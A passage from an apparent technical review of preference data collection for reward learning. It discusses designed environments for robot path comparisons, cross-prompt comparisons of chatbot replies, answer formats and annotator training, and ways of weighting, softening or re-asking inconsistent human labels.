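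max over environments θ [ max over path pairs (A, B) possible in θ of F(A, B; θ) ]

The inner search works within a fixed environment. It draws many sets of weights from the current distribution, keeps a few that differ as much as possible, and plans the best path for each. Every path is therefore ideal for someone whose preferences the program has not yet ruled out. The search then calculates the information gain for each pair of paths and returns the pair with the highest gain.

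The outer search decides where to put the objects. It proposes a layout, runs the inner search on it and records the gain. Because each trial is slow, it uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and next tries a layout whose predicted gain is high or very uncertain. A neural network first compresses each possible layout into 20 numbers, so the search has fewer dimensions to cover. After a fixed number of trials, the person sees the best pair of paths, both in the same environment. The next question may use a different environment.

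On a table without electronics, someone who worries about laptops and someone who doesn't would have the same ideal path, so CRED could not use that table to distinguish them. Their ideal paths differ when a laptop sits on the direct line, so the outer search would score that layout higher.

In simulations with ten artificial people, the correlation between the true and estimated rewards reached 0.979 on the table, 0.906 for a delivery robot choosing between streets with different surfaces, and 0.998 in a game of landing a spacecraft in wind. On the table, it passed 0.95 within ten questions. An alternative method, which planned paths using the average estimated weights and added some random moves, levelled off at about 0.6.

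When Tung and colleagues removed the outer search, CRED learned more slowly or ended up less accurate in all three tasks. The same happened when they kept the outer search but replaced the inner one with paths for the average weights. Choosing environments at random was also worse than searching for them, with one exception. In the delivery task, random paths in random environments were competitive with CRED and did better than the other randomised versions, probably because those paths didn't have to reach the destination and so varied more.

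### The study with 25 people

Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task in the table and delivery tasks. Each person tried CRED and two alternatives, in random order: random paths in random environments, and paths for the average weights in a fixed environment. The paths appeared as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene. These are the medians:

| | CRED | Random paths and environments | Average weights, fixed environment |
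|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| "Easy to choose" (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its advantage over random paths in reward correlation on the table. That is surprising, since CRED's median there was 0.97 and the median for random paths was 0.75. But both methods had a few very poor results, which Tung and colleagues suggest came from people who didn't follow the instructions.

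These results are good for six questions. They are weaker evidence about the effect of changing the environment, because CRED differed from each alternative in how it generated paths as well as in how it chose environments. A version of CRED with a fixed environment would have separated the two effects, but the researchers tested it only in simulation. The ease ratings have the same problem. People may have found CRED's questions easier because the layouts were clearer, or because its paths were purposeful while random paths can wander. Nobody answered the same question twice, so the study can't show whether people also answered the easier questions more consistently.

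The participants weren't expressing their own preferences either. The researchers told them to avoid electronics on the table and asphalt on the streets, and scored the results against weights the researchers had chosen. For the delivery task, the instructions added that grass might be less energy-efficient, and the "true" weights made grass 20 times as bad as concrete. A careful person could easily have penalised grass less, which may be one reason why every method scored lower on that task.

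### Tests in environments the program has not seen

A correlation between true and estimated rewards doesn't show how a robot will behave somewhere new. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, an earlier paper on the same method, tested this with ten simulated people. In one task, an agent crossed a grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass. The program learned from one grid, plus any variations that it designed itself, and the researchers tested it on three others. In the other task, it learned from a toy map with 9 junctions and had to find routes on a real street map. The table gives the average shortfall from the best possible reward in the test environments:

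| How the program generated paths | Environments in the questions | Shortfall, grids | Shortfall, streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | One | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| For the average weights | One | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| For the average weights | Designed | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| For several different weights | One | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| For several different weights (CRED) | Designed | 0.7% | 0.01% |

The last two rows come closest to a fair comparison of one environment with several, because their paths come from the same procedure. Varying the environment cut the shortfall from 4.5% to 0.7% on the grids and from 1.7% to almost nothing on the streets. Only the grid result was statistically significant, and individual results varied widely. With paths for the average weights, varying the environment helped slightly on the grids and seemed to do harm on the streets, so new environments are not enough if the two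 paths in them don't differ usefully.

The simulated people had the same weights in every environment, which is a stated assumption of the paper. Real people may care more about clearance at a desk than in a kitchen. If so, the number of environments matters for another reason, which the procedure below addresses.

Frye and Feige found a similar benefit for agents that had to move a box without trapping it. Agents that had learned from a simulated teacher in 20 or 40 other layouts needed fewer questions to master ten new ones. But the teacher never made a mistake, so this too is evidence about variety, not about how people cope with it.

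### Comparing replies to different prompts

Some researchers have instead dropped the shared context. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the choice model does not require two replies to answer the same prompt, and that comparing replies to different prompts should make labels more accurate.

The argument is that rewards differ more between replies to different prompts than between replies to the same prompt. Suppose the rewards of replies to one prompt have variance σ², and the average rewards of different prompts have variance τ². The difference between two replies' rewards then has variance 2σ² if they answer the same prompt and 2σ² + 2τ² if they don't. When βσ = 1, an annotator who follows the choice model picks the better of two replies to the same prompt about 67.5% of the time. If τ = σ, comparing replies to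 different prompts doubles the variance and raises this to about 72.5%.

This assumes that β stays the same when the prompts differ, but the case for a shared environment relies on β being lower when they do. Accuracy here depends on β² times the variance, so a 29% fall in β would cancel the gain. In the health survey by Jonker and colleagues, β was 25% lower without overlap than with it, and a similar fall here would remove most of the benefit. Some of the extra accuracy is also in estimating which prompts tend to get better replies, which doesn't help a chatbot choose between replies to the same prompt.

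In the experiments, models trained on cross-prompt labels did better at picking the best of 500 replies to the same prompt. But an existing reward model supplied all the labels, with simulated noise added. It scored each reply separately, and the noise depended only on the gap between the scores, so comparing an answer about cooking with one about tax was no harder than comparing two answers about cooking. If that reward model was trained on same-prompt comparisons, the differences between its scores for different prompts would also be partly arbitrary.

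Cross-prompt comparisons helped most when the replies to each prompt were alike. Sun and colleagues scored ten replies per prompt and paired the two with the middle scores. Programs trained on these same-prompt pairs often learned almost nothing useful. When they paired the best reply with the worst, cross-prompt comparisons added little. Two randomly chosen replies differed in score about as little as the middle pair, so the problem is probably common, but researchers could also address it by generating more varied replies to the same prompt. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) later reported in *Reviving The Classics* that allowing cross-prompt pairs also made labelling more efficient when an algorithm chose which pairs to label.

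Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, put such questions to people. They collected 2,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and of helpful chatbot replies, and allowed ties. Two people agreed with each other this often:

| | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Chatbot replies | 70.1% | 68.8% |

The paper's text gives the average for different prompts as 68%, but these two figures average 65.4%. Agreement was lower with different prompts in both datasets, though only slightly for chatbot replies. These figures measure agreement between people, so they don't show whether each person judged less consistently or people disagreed more with each other about how to compare unlike things.

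People can compare replies to different prompts, and their answers add information that same-prompt comparisons don't provide. When both replies had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost, the annotators (people and ChatGPT) still preferred one of them 71% of the time. In one case where both had lost, a person preferred a weak suggestion about an itchy dog to a chatbot's muddled refusal to give a chilli recipe. When one reply had won and the other had lost, annotators did not favour the earlier winner in 48% of cases. This needn't be inconsistent, although Bansal and colleagues found it surprising. The better of two poor replies to one prompt can easily be worse than the losing reply to another.

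Even these answers don't establish how much a person values each prompt. ChatGPT had to judge which reply better answered its own prompt, and the people used similar criteria. For example, someone could rate a chilli recipe as the better answer and still care much more about her dog.

Bansal and colleagues trained their models on labels from ChatGPT instead of people. A model trained on an equal mix of same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons wrote summaries that beat the reference summaries 71.9% of the time, 4.2 percentage points more often than a model trained on the same number of same-prompt comparisons alone. ChatGPT also judged which summaries were better, so the result partly measures how well each model learned ChatGPT's preferences. They warn that some pairs are too different to compare, such as an answer about fried rice and an answer about stealing a neighbour's wifi, and suggest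 pairing fairly similar prompts.

### Sharing within questions and varying between them

For most studies, the best plan is to show both behaviours in the same environment, change the environment between questions, and test the result in environments that no question used. A single environment is enough if the robot will only work at one table.

The researcher should start by listing what the robot will encounter in use, including rare objects for which mistakes would be serious, and check that each one distinguishes the two paths in at least some questions. The researcher can easily check this before anyone answers by using the matrix Σ in the bound by Zhu and colleagues, which depends only on the recordings. If Σ shows almost no variation in some combination of features, the answers will provide almost no information about it, and the researcher should add a layout in which it varies.

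A study doesn't need a new table for every question. Suppose the weight that a person gives to clearance varies between tables with a standard deviation of v, and a single answer measures it with an error of s. If N answers are spread evenly over K randomly chosen tables, the standard error of the average weight is

√(v²/K + s²/N)

With v = 0.3, s = 3 and 200 answers, the error is 0.37 for one table, 0.22 for 20 tables and 0.21 for 200. Twenty tables reduce the error nearly as much as 200 do, and they give the person ten questions to get used to each one. With one table, the error can't fall below 0.3 however many questions she answers.

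If the robot will also choose where to work, the researcher needs some questions that compare tables. Twenty tables have 19 unknown differences in value, so linking them all takes at least 19 different pairs, with several answers for each pair because these answers may be noisier. The researcher should ask directly which table the robot should serve first, and keep these answers separate from the path comparisons.

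Before collecting any answers, the researcher should set aside several tables for testing, some with objects in new combinations. The learned reward should predict people's choices on these tables about as well as it predicts new choices on the training tables. If it does much worse, the study needs more varied tables, because more answers on the old ones will not fix the problem. The researcher should also let the robot plan its own paths on the test tables and ask people to judge them, because a planner selects paths that the reward overrates, and a fixed set of recordings may not include any. If the robot later meets an object that never distinguished two paths in the study, it should keep the cup away from that object or ask a person what to do.

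## Answer formats, instructions and question length

After choosing the tables and the paths, a researcher still has to decide how people may answer, what to tell them first and how much to ask of each person. These choices are easy to change, but some make answers more consistent by changing what the answers mean.

### Forced choices, ties and grades

In a forced choice, the person has to pick path A or path B. If she barely prefers one, her answer is close to random, but the program can't distinguish it from a confident answer. An "about equal" option lets her point out such cases. A graded answer lets her say whether her choice is slightly better or much better.

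Suppose path B is worth either 2 units more than path A or 2 units less, with equal probability, and β = 1. The person answers from a noisy impression of the gap. If ties are allowed, she says "about equal" when the impression is within 1 unit of zero. In the graded format, she says one path is "much better" when the impression is more than 2 units from zero.

| Format | Possible answers | Bits per answer |
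|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A, B | 0.47 |
| With ties | A, about equal, B | 0.52 |
| Graded | A much better, A slightly better, B slightly better, B much better | 0.53 |

The richer formats yield 10–12% more information here. But the program needs an estimate of each person's thresholds between answers, because one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Poor estimates could lose more information than the richer formats add.

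People can also use a tie to avoid a difficult decision. *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior* (Swait and Adamowicz, 1999) reviews experiments in which some people put off a hard choice or fell back on a default. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when researchers add an "I don't know" option. "About equal" and "can't tell" are therefore worth offering separately, because only "about equal" is evidence about the gap, and it suggests the gap is small.

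### Separate ratings

Annotators can also score each reply separately, and the researcher can infer their preference from the scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested the common belief that direct choices give better data. They used 720 prompts, each with two replies, from a dataset published by Anthropic. Two people judged each pair, from a group of 33 annotators recruited through a graduate computer science course. The annotators judged the same pairs in both formats at different times, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 in one format, and in the other choosing A, B or neither and saying how large the difference was.

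| | Two people, separate scores | Two people, direct choices | One person, both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| A tie and a preference | 32% | 22% | 28% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% | 12% |

Direct choices produced slightly more identical answers but also more opposite ones, because scores produced more ties. After allowing for chance, agreement was almost the same (a weighted kappa of 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for choices). Scoring needs 1,440 judgements instead of 720, but each requires reading only one reply.

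The last column is more surprising, because people agreed with themselves across formats barely more than they agreed with each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. They may be right, but the study has no baseline because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same format. If the flip rate were only 0.1, people would give opposite answers 18% of the time even if the format never changed, so ordinary inconsistency could explain all of the 12%.

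They also found that most pairs that sharply divided people in one format did not do so in the other. The overlap was 25%, compared with about 11% if the two sets were unrelated. They take this to mean that difficulty depends more on the format than on the pair. However, whether two people disagree sharply over a pair is partly chance, so the overlap would be low even if the same pairs were hard in both formats.

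### Why ratings and choices can reverse

Older experiments give better evidence that the format itself can reverse a preference. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported that people's preferences between bets could reverse when they priced the bets instead of choosing between them, and the casino experiment described earlier found the same pattern. Pricing a bet draws attention to the money. Similarly, asking people how many seconds of delay a safer path for the robot would be worth may lead them to give time more weight than they would when choosing between paths.

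Christopher Hsee described a different cause in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996). He asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, but people who saw only one offered more for the intact one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

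A clearance of 30 cm is probably like the number of entries, and a visible wobble is like the torn cover. Someone who rates one path at a time will notice the wobble but may not know how to judge the clearance. A path with 30 cm of clearance looks much safer when it is shown next to one with 10 cm.

The better format depends on the purpose. A chatbot user normally sees one reply, so a separate rating may better predict her satisfaction. But a second reply can reveal a factual error that she would otherwise have missed, and the error matters whether or not she notices it. Choices therefore seem better for qualities that have real consequences but are hard to judge from one reply. Ratings can also be used to compare replies to different prompts, which is not possible with same-prompt choices.

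### Training people to follow a rule

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's judgements fit a choice model, whereas most researchers try to fit the model to people. They wanted people to judge either by the reward collected or by regret, the two accounts that Knox and colleagues had compared earlier. They used a delivery game in which a van earns or loses points as it crosses a grid, and taught everyone the points first. Both paths in each question started from the same position.

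The researchers tried three kinds of help. The first displayed each path's collected reward or regret. This is only a proof of concept, because a real researcher doesn't know the reward function in advance. The second trained participants to work out the quantity themselves. They judged six practice pairs without guidance and twelve with feedback. They then judged 50 pairs for the study, with a question that named the quantity. The third changed only the wording of the question.

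The table shows how often people's answers matched each rule, first without help and then with it:

| Help | Collected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Wording of the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Training worked for both rules when people stayed in the same game, although about one in four answers still did not follow the rule. It also made people more decisive. Out of 500 answers, the untrained group chose "can't tell" 27 times, the group trained on regret 9 times, and the group trained on collected reward 3 times.

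Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards collected reward. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" made no clear difference, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van at random, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote a question to encourage a third rule, based on where the van ended up, but the question moved people significantly towards regret.

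When people learned the regret rule in one game and then judged paths in another, the training had no effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. These people rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 for those who had learned the simpler rule. But 2.4 is still towards the easy end, and untrained people already followed the regret rule 73% of the time, so there was less room for improvement.

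Except in the experiment with numbers on the screen, each group had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests counted answers instead of people, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest. The study measured how well people followed a rule, not whether they repeated their answers.

Following the rule more closely did not always lead to a better reward function. Answers from people trained on collected reward gave poor results, probably because few of the randomly generated pairs included a path that finished early. Without such pairs, a constant added to the reward for every step cancels out, as in the example of the box in the corner. Adding 50 artificial comparisons that included such a path improved the results, which suggests that the choice of pairs, rather than the training, caused the problem.

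### Telling people what to look at

A quicker way to help people is to tell them which feature the robot is unsure about. Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people and the simulated coffee robot. They gave participants four aims: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from both the laptop and a person. The robot had already learned from simulated demonstrations that neglected either the laptop or the person. In the conditions with an explanation, the researchers named the neglected feature in a message and asked participants to "focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories".

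Each participant answered ten questions about each neglected feature in four conditions. The conditions varied whether the message was present and which of two sets of starting beliefs was used. One set was taken directly from the demonstrations, and the other left out what the demonstrations implied about the neglected feature.

After ten questions, the message had significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and so had the corrected starting beliefs. The two helped about equally, and combining them helped most. People also found the questions easier with the message (p = 0.002) and understood their purpose better (p = 0.026). Their rating of mental and physical workload fell from about 25 to about 17 out of 100.

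However, participants did not feel significantly more able to teach the robot what it needed to know, and they did not significantly prefer the conditions with the message. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally.

In simulation, adding the message to the uncorrected starting beliefs eventually made the learned reward worse. The simulated person obeyed the message completely, so her answers contained no information about the other features and could not correct mistakes about them. Real people, however, did better with the message than without it, even when the starting beliefs were uncorrected. They may have judged one feature more accurately than four, a benefit the simulation left out because it kept β the same. They may also have kept the other aims in mind despite the message. Repeating some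 questions with and without the message would show whether the message reduced the flip rate.

The message always named the right feature because the researchers supplied it. A robot that has to identify the feature itself will sometimes direct people to the wrong one.

### Does the help change the preference?

If preferences are partly constructed during the question, as Slovic argued, then telling people what to look at may change what they prefer. Suppose path B is better by 3 units on clearance and worse by 2 on time, so better overall by 1. With β = 1, the person chooses B 73% of the time and her retest agreement is 61%. If a message about the laptop makes her give clearance 50% more weight, path B seems better by 2.5. She then chooses it 92% of the time, and her retest agreement rises to 86%. The message appears to have made her more reliable, but the program will overestimate how much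 she cares about clearance.

Discussion between annotators raises the same concern. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, cite an earlier project in which researchers compared summaries. The researchers agreed on 65–80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on 95% of those they had discussed. The researchers may have pointed out errors to each other, or the more confident person may have persuaded the other.

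Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods change how people use their reward function to answer, not the function itself. This is plausible in the delivery game, because the researchers assigned the points and "Which path has the higher score so far?" has a correct answer. For the same reason, the experiment can't show that training leaves people's own values unchanged. People trained on collected reward could apply the rule even though they only partly accepted it, rating their agreement at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among those trained on regret. That is harmless if the program is given the rule they used, but nobody can calculate a score in this way for a chatbot's answer to a political question.

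A better defence is that no question is neutral. "Which path do you prefer?" produced answers closer to regret than to collected reward, so leaving people without instructions doesn't avoid the problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that two differently worded questions can provide complementary information. For example, someone can consistently say that winning a lottery is better than losing it and that buying the ticket was a mistake. A program that knows which question each answer addresses can learn from both.

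The researcher can test for unwanted influence by showing the message to a random half of the participants. The robot learns one behaviour from each half's answers, and all participants later compare the two behaviours without being shown any message. If both halves prefer the behaviour learned from the group that saw the message, the message probably made that group's answers more accurate. If only that group prefers it, the message may have changed what they wanted.

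### How much people can handle

So far, β has mostly been a property of the person. Swait and Adamowicz let it depend on effort E and complexity H:

P(option i) = exp(β(E, H) · Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β(E, H) · Vⱼ)

Vᵢ is the value of option i. Someone who makes no effort chooses at random, so each of J options has a probability of 1/J. More effort raises β and more complexity lowers it. People have limited effort and use it where a good choice matters most to them, so they may make less effort when a stranger asks them questions about robots.

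Swait and Adamowicz measure complexity by the entropy of the choice probabilities, the same formula used earlier for uncertainty. Entropy is highest when there are many options and all are about equally attractive. A close pair is therefore harder to judge, both because the gap is small and because β may fall.

If complexity changed only β, a program could correct for it by giving less weight to answers to complex questions. Swait and Adamowicz had found this pattern in choices about five products and services, from frozen orange juice to loans. But *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models* reports that the number of options, the number of attributes and the similarity of the best options changed people's strategies and the values estimated from their choices, as well as the amount of error.

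Swait and Adamowicz (1997), in *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, also found signs that people moved towards simpler rules as the questions became more complex. They fitted a model in which people could switch between different sets of weights. The paper also describes an earlier eye-tracking study in which some people ignored minor attributes, and some counted how many attributes favoured each option without considering by how much.

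Suppose path A is one second faster and slightly smoother, while path B stays 40 cm further from the laptop. Someone who counts attributes will always choose A, because it is better on two of the three. Her retest agreement will be perfect, but her answers won't show how much she cares about the laptop. Overloading people can therefore make their answers more consistent but less useful.

The simplest question may not always be best. Some researchers cited by Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people try harder when a choice is harder, at least up to a point. *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (2010) notes that a very simple design may leave out things that influence real decisions.

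### More options per question

Showing more options per question can save time if people still choose consistently. Suppose one of four paths is better than the other three by 2 units, each is equally likely to be the best, and β = 1. Asking for the best of the four yields 0.68 bits. Splitting the same four into two pairs yields 0.47 bits in total, because one of the pairs contains two equally good paths. But if choosing among four lowers β by more than about 18%, the two pairs yield more.

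Gooding and colleagues show that a richer task can reduce agreement between annotators. Six trained annotators had spent at least six months choosing the best of five summaries. They then switched to an interface where they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked and could highlight matching words in the text. Average agreement on the best summary fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46, and the task took longer.

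The drop doesn't show that highlighting is harmful, because the interface, the task and the documents all changed at the same time. Unfamiliarity probably contributed too, since kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may praise a new tool to please their employer, so it is safer to record what annotators do than to rely on their opinions.

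### Learning and fatigue

Swait and Adamowicz expect people in a long survey to learn how to answer, then apply what they have learned, and finally tire and take shortcuts. Using their model, they found that people's strategies did change as the survey went on. Some of the studies they cite found fatigue, but one suggests that it is minimal.

Evidence for early learning is stronger. It includes the improvement with the new interface and the early dip in consistency that Jonker and colleagues found in their health survey. Consistency did not decline later in that survey, so 20 short questions seem reasonable. But watching 20 pairs of recordings takes longer than reading 20 short tables, so the limit for recordings could be lower.

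Answers from a tired person still contain some information. If β falls from 1 to 0.7, an answer about a gap of 2 units provides 0.28 bits instead of 0.47. The greater danger is that the program keeps β at 1 and so gives the late answers too much weight. The researcher can avoid this by estimating β separately for different parts of the session. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011) took a similar approach in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, giving people surveys with different numbers of questions and options and letting the noise in their choice model depend on both.

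### A checklist for a pilot

A small pilot can settle many of these choices before the main study:

1. Ask a few people to think aloud as they answer. Rewrite the question if they understand it differently.
2. Test both formats on the same pairs, and repeat some pairs within each format. The format matters if people reverse more often between formats than within one.
3. Count "about equal" and "can't tell" separately. Many ties suggest that the pairs are too close, while many "can't tell" answers suggest unclear recordings or instructions.
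4. Start with a few practice questions, put the rest in random order, and compare β early and late in the session.
5. Record how long people take and how often they change an answer. Ask them to rate the difficulty of each choice, as the researchers did in *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*.
6. Withhold any training or explanation from a random half of the participants.
7. Choose the design whose answers best predict new choices for each minute of people's time, even if another design has higher retest agreement.

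## What to do with inconsistent answers

Even a well-piloted study will produce some inconsistent answers. The researcher can keep them all and use a choice model that allows for errors, give some answers less weight, repeat the questions, or discard the answers that look unreliable. Each option relies on an assumption about why the answers vary, and ordinary preference data often can't show whether that assumption is true.

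### Keeping every answer

The simplest option is to add slips to the choice model. If a person answers at random a fraction λ of the time and otherwise follows the logistic formula, then

P(B over A) = (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−β(R(B) − R(A)))) + λ/2

This limits the damage one mistake can do. Suppose the program is deciding whether path A or path B is better by 6 units, with β = 1, and the person presses the wrong key. Under the plain logistic formula, that answer multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis by about 400. With λ = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 18. The formula with λ assumes that slips are equally common on every question and favour neither path. Questions with an obvious answer can be used to estimate λ, since people who get 5% of them wrong are probably guessing 10% of the time.

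A researcher can also leave the labels unchanged and guard against errors in what a model learns from them. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, trained a reward model that gives each reply several separate scores, then tuned a chatbot on a mixture of the most confident score and the lowest score. The chatbot did better on several benchmarks than one tuned in the standard way. This method protects against errors that differ between the scores, but if the annotators share a bias, all the scores will probably contain it.

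### Weighting answers by reliability

Suppose two annotators compare the same two paths for the coffee robot. The first has a flip rate of 0.1 and chooses B, and the second has a flip rate of 0.3 and chooses A. A majority vote is tied, but Bayes' rule gives each answer a weight of

w = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

The first answer, from the steadier annotator, has a weight of 2.20, and the second has a weight of 0.85. Starting from equal odds, the log-odds in favour of B are 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35, so the probability that B is the better path is about 79%. If three annotators with a flip rate of 0.3 all chose A, their total weight would be 2.54 against her 2.20, and the probability that A is better would be 59%.

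The calculation assumes that the two annotators want the same thing and make errors independently. If one cares about speed and the other about the laptop, both may have answered correctly, and the 79% doesn't apply because there is no single better path. The calculation also assumes that the flip rates are right. If the first annotator's flip rate is really 0.2, the probability falls to 63%.

Measuring one person's flip rate accurately takes many repeats. Someone who repeats all ten of her answers has an estimated flip rate of zero and therefore an infinite weight, so no number of other people could outvote her. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each person's estimate towards the group average:

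estimate = ω × (her own figure) + (1 − ω) × (the average), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance from real differences between people, and V is the variance due to chance in one person's figure. In the labelling experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, agreement averaged 74.2% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.1. That makes ω about 0.48, so the least consistent person's estimate moves from 67.5% to 71%. Each person had 200 repeats. With 20 each, ω would be about 0.09 and the same person's estimate would be 73.6%, almost the same as everyone else's. Unless annotators differ much more than these did, a short retest gives little reason to weight them differently.

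Shrinkage has also helped with a related problem, differences in how people use rating scales. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a separate baseline and slope for each of 1,394 people in the PRISM data, to convert a reward model's output into the score that person would give. The typical prediction error on the 100-point scale was 25.5 points with one conversion for everyone, 23.7 with separate conversions and 23.3 with shrinkage. Most of the improvement came from the baselines. However, the share of pairs in which the model predicted the preferred reply stayed at 68.3%, because changing a person's baseline or multiplying by a positive slope doesn't change which of two replies scores higher. The method is therefore useful for ratings, but it hasn't been shown to help with flipped choices.

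Without retests, a program can estimate each person's flip rate from how often they disagree with the others, but it then treats unusual preferences as errors. This approach goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979).

### Estimating β for each person or question

Since flip rates depend on the gap between the options, a researcher may prefer to estimate β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* does this by giving people a known reward function and asking them to answer accordingly. For comparisons, the estimate is the β that maximises

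Σ ln[1 / (1 + exp(−βdᵢ))]

where dᵢ is the reward of the option the person chose minus the reward of the other one. If every gap is 2 units and she gets 18 of 20 answers right, β is ln(9)/2, or about 1.1. The method assumes that people judge what they want themselves as reliably as they follow an assigned rule. If they don't, the estimate of β will be too high.

When in doubt, the researcher should choose a low β. Fitting β didn't help when the paper's simulated people were too optimistic. This was partly because the best-fitting β differed between reward functions, so a value estimated from known rewards didn't transfer to unknown ones.

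A wrong β can also make the program request the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A program that assumed β = 1 for both kinds of feedback underrated the comparisons, and correcting β was particularly important when the program chose what to request. When the default β was too high for every kind of feedback, correcting it mattered more when the program interpreted the answers. In the paper's study with seven people, fitting β was especially helpful when the program could choose between comparisons and demonstrations.

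A retest estimates the product of β and the reward gap, not β alone. In the choice model, this product equals ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for the first annotator above and 0.85 for the second. The difference could mean that the first annotator is 2.6 times as careful, or that she cares 2.6 times as much about the difference between the paths.

β can also vary between answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* has a language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the chosen answer, and then sets

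β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. D depends on which answer the person chose, whereas some earlier methods lowered β for every answer to a difficult question, which also reduced the influence of people who avoided the trap.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed β gave the unbiased answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the new method and 42.4% for the model before this training. The large gain came from the judge's information about which labels were wrong. The new method improved on the fixed β by over 80 percentage points for 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types where the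 judge was close to guessing.

The judge therefore acts like a second annotator who can overrule the first. That is reasonable when the question has a correct answer, and the researchers used questions with known answers to set k and θ and to correct the judge's direction. Matters of taste would have no such check, and lowering β could replace the annotator's preference with the judge's. The researchers acknowledge the risk of paternalism but argue that their method reinterprets answers only where psychologists have long documented a bias.

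### Softening the labels

Most reward models learn from labels of 1 for the chosen reply and 0 for the other. If y is the label for B and p is the model's predicted probability that a person picks B, the loss is

−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

With y = 1, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so training keeps widening the gap. If y = 0.8, the loss is lowest at p = 0.8, which is a gap of 1.39 when β = 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that training with this loss matches the model's predicted win rates to the observed ones.

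The best source for a soft label is the share of repeated answers that favoured B. This assumes that the repeats are independent and that the researcher wants the program to learn how often people choose B, including any wavering. If there is only one answer per question, the researcher can replace every 1 with 1 − ε and every 0 with ε, but this counts the noise twice. If people choose B 80% of the time and ε is 0.2, the average label for B is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The program still ranks B higher, but the learned gap is 0.75 when it should be 1.39.

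Soft labels can also make confidence look like strength of preference. In the example of the two annotators, 79% is the probability that B is better, and B might be better by a tiny amount or a large one. But a program that receives 0.79 as a label will learn that people choose B 79% of the time.

A tie is a soft label with y = 0.5. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, found some evidence that ties are useful. Fifty people judged each pair of clips of a simulated walker learning to stand, walk or run, and the majority answer became the label. After the first round of labels, the walker did better in all three tasks with the human labels than with computer-generated labels that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers attribute this to ties, which people often chose and the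 computer never did. But they did not test the human labels with the ties removed, and by the end of training the computer's labels gave better results.

### Asking again

When two annotators disagree, the researcher can ask the more consistent one again. If she chose B the first time and chooses it again, the probability that B is better rises from 79% to 97%. If she switches to A, it falls to 30%. On average, her second answer gives 0.36 bits of information, compared with 0.53 bits for her answer to a new question that splits the hypotheses evenly. Asking again therefore makes sense mainly when the pair itself matters, for example because it belongs to the test set.

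These figures assume that her errors are independent, so the researcher should swap the sides or change the camera angle before asking again.

### Does discarding answers help?

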